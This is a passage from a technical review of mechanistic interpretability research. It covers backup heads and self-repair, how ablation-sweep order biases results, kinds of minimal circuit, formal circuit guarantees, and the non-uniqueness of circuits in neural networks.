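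The paper acknowledges that its main experiments cover one task at a single answer token, that its GPT-2 test covers ten heads, and that the responses level off once the signal goes past full reversal. The results also don't rule out a component that has almost no link to the core in the intact network and becomes active only after an ablation.

### Where the two accounts conflict

"Opposition" here can mean that a component helps the right answer less when the core's signal is stronger, or that it works against the right answer outright. A negative slope shows only the first, so the component may still help in the intact network. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small do, with a direct contribution of 0.57. The Qwen neuron works against the right verdict at every dose between λ = 1 and λ = −1, and supports it only at doses well beyond full reversal.

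The difference determines whether anything has taken over the core's function. When the core carries no information about the answer, a component can favour the right answer only if it gets information from elsewhere. A component with a positive "own" term is therefore a second source of the answer, or a backup in the ordinary sense, while one with a negative term only opposes the right answer less. GPT-2 Small keeps a logit difference of 2.29 without its main heads. Reduced opposition alone can't produce a preference for "Mary", so some other part of the network must carry information about which name is right.

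The accounts agree on more than their wording suggests. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0 in the formula for the dormant backup, the backup contributes (1 − q) · w, which is linear in q and happens to reach zero at the core's normal strength. Even a perfectly dormant backup can therefore follow the linear law, and conditional co-ablation would detect it by comparing two points on the line. Both papers also find that rescaling in layer normalisation is not the main cause of the responses they measured.

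The two explanations predict different results when the core is only partly weakened. The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat until the core's signal became weak enough and then rise, whereas a backup with a standing link to the core would respond to the first small reduction. The best evidence on the backup heads comes from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which weakened the main heads a quarter at a time, from intact to fully removed. Removing a backup at each stage caused average drops of 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These drops grow in almost equal steps, which favours a standing link.

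However, these figures are averages over heads and prompts, and the average could be a straight line even if each prompt had a sudden switch at a different strength. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted their lines to averages over prompts, so the same could be true of their data.

An experiment to separate the accounts would weaken all three main heads together, on one prompt at a time, using a range of strengths with many close to normal. It would measure each backup separately and compare its slope near λ = 1 with its average slope from λ = 1 to λ = 0. If the two slopes are similar, the link was already active. If the slope near λ = 1 is close to zero but the average slope is not, the backup switched on. Even very small changes would be measurable because repeated runs on the same prompt give essentially the same output.

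One version of the experiment should also hold the strong suppressing head fixed. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled that head along with the core, the curved response of another head in the circuit became straight. An apparent switch in one component may therefore come from another component between it and the core.

The same protocol could settle a disagreement about head 6 in layer 10. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main heads were off. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it, but they altered two main heads instead of three and measured the head's total effect rather than its direct contribution. With different reference values, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

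### Early and late steps of a sweep

The figures for GPT-2 Small show how self-repair distorts a backward sweep. Suppose the sweep removes the two groups of heads in turn and leaves the other 133 on.

| Removed first | Drop from the first group | Drop from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Main heads | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Backup heads | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Whichever group is removed second appears to cause more than three quarters of the damage. If backups explain the plateau, the early removals use up spare capacity, and the later drop in performance results from removing both groups. This is another reason to re-rank the remaining components after each important removal.

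The dose account gives a different reason to distrust the early steps. Suppose a core component adds 10 points and a counterweight subtracts 60% of whatever the core adds, so the network scores 4. Removing the core first lowers the score by only 4 points. Removing the counterweight first raises the score to 10, and removing the core then lowers it by 10. The core's measured effect depends on the order even though this network has no backup. In a real sweep, the effect also depends on the off-value, because that sets the dose. By the late steps, many components are off at once, and nobody has tested the linear law under that condition.

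A forward sweep avoids only part of the problem. It can show directly that the backups are a second source of the answer, by switching them on while the main heads are off. But whichever group is switched on second looks unimportant. In the same setting, adding the main heads first raises the logit difference by 1.00, and the backups then add only 0.30. In the opposite order, the backups add 1.02 and the main heads add 0.28.

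A full forward sweep also starts with the other 133 heads off, including earlier heads that determine where the name-copying heads attend, so a backup may do nothing when it is switched on. Counterweights can't oppose anything while they are off, so, as with suppressors, the first components switched on may score higher than they would in the intact network.

A third way to measure the main heads is to remove them while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference then falls by 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups can respond. Anyone trying to delete a behaviour from a model needs the 0.28 figure, because the backups will respond when the model is used. The 0.85 figure and the direct contribution of 2.52 are more informative about what the main heads were doing.

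## Whether there is one right set of components

The name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small look important or nearly redundant depending on which group a sweep switches first. The set a sweep returns may therefore be the mechanism, or only one of several sets that would pass the same test. How many sets pass depends partly on how small a set has to be, since the full network is itself sufficient.

### Four kinds of minimal set

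Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal". A sufficient set is:

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one member whose removal makes it insufficient
- locally minimal if removing any single member makes it insufficient
- subset-minimal if removing any group of members makes it insufficient
- the smallest possible if no sufficient set has fewer members

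Their example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

```
v1 = x2          v2 = x1          v3 = x1
v4 = x1 ⊕ x2     v5 = x1 ⊕ x2     v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0
output = v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6 = x2
```

Identical components cancel, so the output always equals x2. A set is sufficient if setting the other components to 0 leaves the output equal to x2 on every input.

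| Set | Strongest description that fits | Why no stronger one fits |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | v6 can go |
| {v1, v2, v3} | Locally minimal | v2 and v3 can go together |
| {v2, v4} | Subset-minimal | {v1} is smaller |
| {v1} | Smallest possible | |

Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their example of a quasi-minimal set. It is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five components makes it insufficient. Of the 64 possible sets, 16 are sufficient, and five of those are subset-minimal: {v1} and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5.

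### What a sweep can deliver

A sweep that stops at a threshold guarantees only a quasi-minimal set. In a forward sweep, the last component added took the score over the threshold, so removing it takes the score back below. The other components may be unnecessary. For example, the earlier toy sweep in the order C, D, E, A, B ended with D and E on, although neither was needed to reach 8. Pruning that starts with the least important component and stops before the first harmful removal has the same weakness.

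An experimenter can do better by keeping any component that turns out to be needed and testing the rest. Repeating such passes until no single component can be removed without making the set insufficient gives a locally minimal set. If sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a sufficient set insufficient, one pass is enough and the result is subset-minimal. Suppose the pass kept component c because removing it would have left an insufficient set. Any subset of the final result that lacks c is contained in that insufficient set, so by monotonicity it is also insufficient.

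Both suppressors and XOR can make sufficiency non-monotone. Pruning the XOR network removes only v6, whatever the testing order, because each of the other five components is necessary while the rest are on. The search therefore ends with five components, even though v1 alone is sufficient.

If a quasi-minimal set is good enough, the experimenter doesn't need to measure the whole curve. Hadad and colleagues explain that Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), who introduced quasi-minimality, find such a set by binary search. With GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads in a fixed order, one would first test the top 192. If they are sufficient, the next test uses the top 96, and if not, the top 288. Each test halves the range between a size that fails and a size that passes, so after at most nine tests the two sizes differ by a single head, which is the breaking point.

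This search can miss a much smaller set if the curve crosses the threshold more than once. Suppose the top 50 to 149 heads are sufficient, the top 150 to 249 are not, and any larger number is sufficient again. The first test, at 192 heads, fails, so the search moves to larger sets and ends at 250 heads.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

A sweep along a fixed order cannot be relied on to find the smallest sufficient set. For example, a network might succeed only if all of its OR gates are active, with each switchable component feeding several gates. The smallest sufficient set is then the smallest group of components that together feed every gate. Finding this group is the minimum hitting set problem, whose yes-or-no version is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

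Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham used computational complexity theory to study how hard circuit discovery is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) cite this line of work in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for the conclusion that listing every circuit in a complex model is intractable. They also take it as a sign that there may be fundamental limits on what interpretability can establish.

Such results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues use the relation between sufficient and jointly necessary sets to search more efficiently. If sufficiency is monotone, the smallest set that shares a member with every jointly necessary set is also the smallest sufficient set. Their algorithm finds the small jointly necessary sets first. In the toy network with a threshold of 10, it works as follows:

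1. Removing single components shows that {A}, {B} and {E} are each jointly necessary.
2. The smallest set that meets all three is {A, B, E}. It scores only 6, but no sufficient set can have fewer than three members.
3. The only pair that doesn't contain A, B or E is {C, D}, and removing it also breaks the behaviour.
4. The smallest set that meets all four is {A, B, C, E} or {A, B, D, E}. Either scores 10, so no set of three is enough.

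This takes eight tests instead of 32, but the number of groups to test still rises steeply with the size of the important jointly necessary sets.

### Guarantees over a range of inputs

A circuit that matches the full model on sample inputs may still fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove two properties over continuous ranges. Under the input guarantee, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's for every input within a small distance of the chosen examples. Under the patching guarantee, the output on the chosen examples stays within tolerance whatever values the "off" components take, as long as some input in a given region could produce those values.

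The proof of the input guarantee joins the network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then bounds the difference between the two outputs over the whole region. For the patching guarantee, the two parts get separate inputs, and the full network supplies the circuit's off-values.

Requiring both guarantees together makes sufficiency monotone if the region for off-values includes the region for inputs and any mixture of possible activations counts as possible. The test then already covers the case in which an "off" component takes its normal value, so switching that component on cannot make a sufficient circuit fail. A single pruning pass then provably returns a subset-minimal circuit.

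The experiments used small image networks from verification benchmarks. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and filters in the networks for the other three datasets. Hadad and colleagues ran the same pruning algorithm twice on each of 100 batches, once testing circuits on samples and once requiring the input guarantee.

| Dataset | Circuit size, samples | Robust over the whole region | Circuit size, proof | Average time for the proof |
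|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sample-based search took under a second on average, but most of its circuits failed on some input close to the images they came from. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. When the off-values could vary, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or means as off-values met the patching guarantee.

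A proof of this kind covers only images inside the tested regions. It also doesn't show that the circuit is unique, since several subset-minimal circuits could each have such a proof. The method can't yet handle the largest models, where Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools remain limited.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues counted the circuits that pass a sufficiency test in networks small enough to check every circuit. One network they trained had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They ran each of its possible circuits as a separate network, and 85 reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly.

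They then tried to describe what each neuron in those circuits computed, using logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, each circuit had 536 descriptions that fitted its activations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's internal steps when the experimenter changed their values. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

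As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, up to about four gates.

The count of 85 circuits overstates the disagreement, because adding a harmless component to a sufficient set produces another sufficient set. At a threshold of 8, for example, the toy network has six sufficient sets, but only two are subset-minimal. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

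They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. So more data and more neurons don't remove the problem, although this network is still tiny compared with a language model.

### Twelve neurons and a two-hop question

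*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* cites a 2026 paper on language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, that found structurally different circuits for the same task, all sparse and faithful. In one of these circuits, no single connection was indispensable. The citing paper's second experiment tested every subset of a small group of neurons.

The study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify Simba, the "bridge", and then answer "Scar". For each question, the study selected 12 neurons and, at the last token of the prompt, replaced their activations with those they had when the model answered only the first step. In this example, the answer counted as flipped if the logit for "Simba" exceeded the logit for "Scar". The study then repeated the test with each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

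| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Questions with non-overlapping subsets that each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The Lion King question needed at least four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

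Ablating any one of these subsets is enough to change the answer, but no subset is enough to produce it alone. Because the rest of the model stays on, each is a jointly necessary set under this kind of ablation. Two such sets that don't overlap are therefore two ways to break the answer, like {A} and {B} in the toy network, where neither component can replace the other. They would be two separate ways to produce the answer only if each were sufficient.

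The neurons' effects were close to additive, which helps explain why the results depended on the model's confidence. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 point. If the margin is just under 2, any two neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into six non-overlapping pairs that each do so. If the margin is just under 7, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap. Consistent with this, non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This cut-off was chosen after some of the results had been seen, so the comparison is exploratory.

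Subsets that had large effects on one wording of a question almost always had large effects on other wordings of the same question, with rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. On different questions, replacing the same neurons typically lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the original question. (A drop of more than 100% means that the margin reversed in favor of the bridge.) So these neurons are tied to particular questions, unlike the steady signal in the capital-questions experiment.

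It is less clear that these neurons represent the bridge itself. Replacing their activations with values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by about 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may be general disruption of the answer. The study also tested the non-overlapping subsets only by their margins, without generating text. It chose the 12 neurons mainly for their individual effects, so it may have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

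### A walking circuit with several substitutes

The connectome study *ApproxBrain* shows that the number of acceptable sets can depend on the tolerance. It tested a published 4,604-neuron simulator of the fruit fly's nerve cord, in which stimulating one neuron makes the motor neurons oscillate as they would in walking. The stimulated neuron and the 144 motor neurons always stayed on. The published circuit consists of these plus three others, numbered 277, 617 and 1167.

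The table gives the average drop in an oscillation score between 0 and 1, over 32 random settings of the simulator's parameters.

| Neurons added to the 145 | Average drop | Passes at 0.05 | Passes at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | No | No |
| 277, 617 | 0.912 | No | No |
| 277, 617, 1167 | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| 277, 617, 86 | 0.078 | No | Yes |
| A different group of four | 0.090 | No | Yes |

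At a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit was the only set of its size found to be sufficient. At 0.10, there were at least three sufficient sets of about that size. Neuron 86 can largely replace neuron 1167 in the published circuit. Removing 1167 still destroys the behaviour because neuron 86 is off during this test, so 1167 appears irreplaceable.

The right set also depended on the behaviour being measured. When the study measured how many motor neurons oscillated, rather than how strongly they oscillated on average, its search kept four extra neurons instead of ten, and the two groups shared only three. Neither search was exhaustive. There are about 15 billion ways to choose just three of the 4,459 neurons that the search could switch, so other circuits may exist even at the stricter tolerance.

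### Testing a circuit against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to underperform it.
- Independence: once the circuit is off, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
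- Minimality: removing any connection should change the score more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

Two tests are more flexible and compare the circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test measures how often the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit. The partial necessity test measures how often removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. In both tests, the target was to beat 90% of the random circuits.

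The researchers applied the strict tests to six published circuits, two of them from transformers compiled from programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated text (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary and John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years (greater-than) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

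In the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues found that the greater-than and "Mary and John" circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. But about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and a fifth of those in the "Mary and John" circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

Removing a circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. The comparison was less clear when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. For the last two circuits, ablating the entire model with paired resampling did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. One reason may be that suppressors keep working when only the circuit is off. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

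Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than failing one. Each strict test assumes that the circuit has the desired property and looks for evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen for the equivalence and independence tests. A circuit passes the flexible tests only if there is enough evidence in its favor.

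The minimality test also removes one connection at a time, so it can't detect a pair like v2 and v3 in the XOR network. The independence test gives some evidence about uniqueness. If a second complete circuit exists outside the first, removing the first should leave the behaviour intact, and the test should fail. But the test can miss alternatives that share a necessary component with the first circuit, because removing that circuit breaks them too.

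### When a set passes only on average

Most of the sufficiency results so far are based on averages over prompts, which can hide complete failures. Suppose the full model scores 10 on each of ten prompts, while a circuit scores 11 on nine of them and 1 on the last. Both average 10, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100% even though it fails on one prompt. The equivalence test would detect a difference, because the circuit outperforms the model on 90% of prompts.

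Averaging scores across prompts can also produce a set that doesn't match what the model uses on any single prompt. In the earlier example, the model relies only on X for some prompts and only on Y for the rest. If it relies on X for 80% of the prompts, {X} has an average score of 8 out of 10, so it is sufficient at a threshold of 8 even though it fails on every prompt that relies on Y. At a threshold of 9, the only sufficient set is {X, Y}, which works on every prompt but is larger than necessary for any one of them.

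The same risk appears in the walking circuit, which was tested across simulator settings instead of prompts. Its score dropped by 0.017 on average, well within the tolerance of 0.05, but by 0.332 in the worst setting. Adding neuron 86 reduced the worst drop to 0.004. *ApproxBrain* therefore reports the worst case alongside the average, and researchers who test circuits on prompts could do the same.

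### Two replies to non-uniqueness

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, which has a long history in the philosophy of science. They cite a dispute over a method for locating an algorithm's variables inside a network. Critics argued that the method might activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, in part, that its explanations were still useful for predicting and manipulating the network.

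This reply works only for the predictions and interventions that researchers have tested. Two circuits that agree on one set of prompts may differ on another. Controlling a behaviour can also require knowing the alternative circuits. In the toy network, someone who knows only that {A, B, C} is sufficient at a threshold of 8 might try to stop the behaviour by switching off C, and fail because D is still on.

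The other reply is to report the whole family of sets. *ApproxBrain* proposes reporting the number of distinct sufficient sets at each size, how much they overlap, and which components appear in most of them. For the toy network at a threshold of 8, reporting both {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} would show that C and D are interchangeable, which neither set shows alone. In large networks, however, a search finds only some of the sets, so a component that appears in every set found may be missing from others. More modestly, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* asks researchers to report how large the effective subsets are, how strongly the model preferred its original answer, and what happens when the replacement values come from other inputs.

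Choosing the smallest set would not always settle which set is right. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In the XOR network, the smallest sufficient set, {v1}, leaves out v2, v3, v4 and v5, even though removing any one of them from the full network changes its output.
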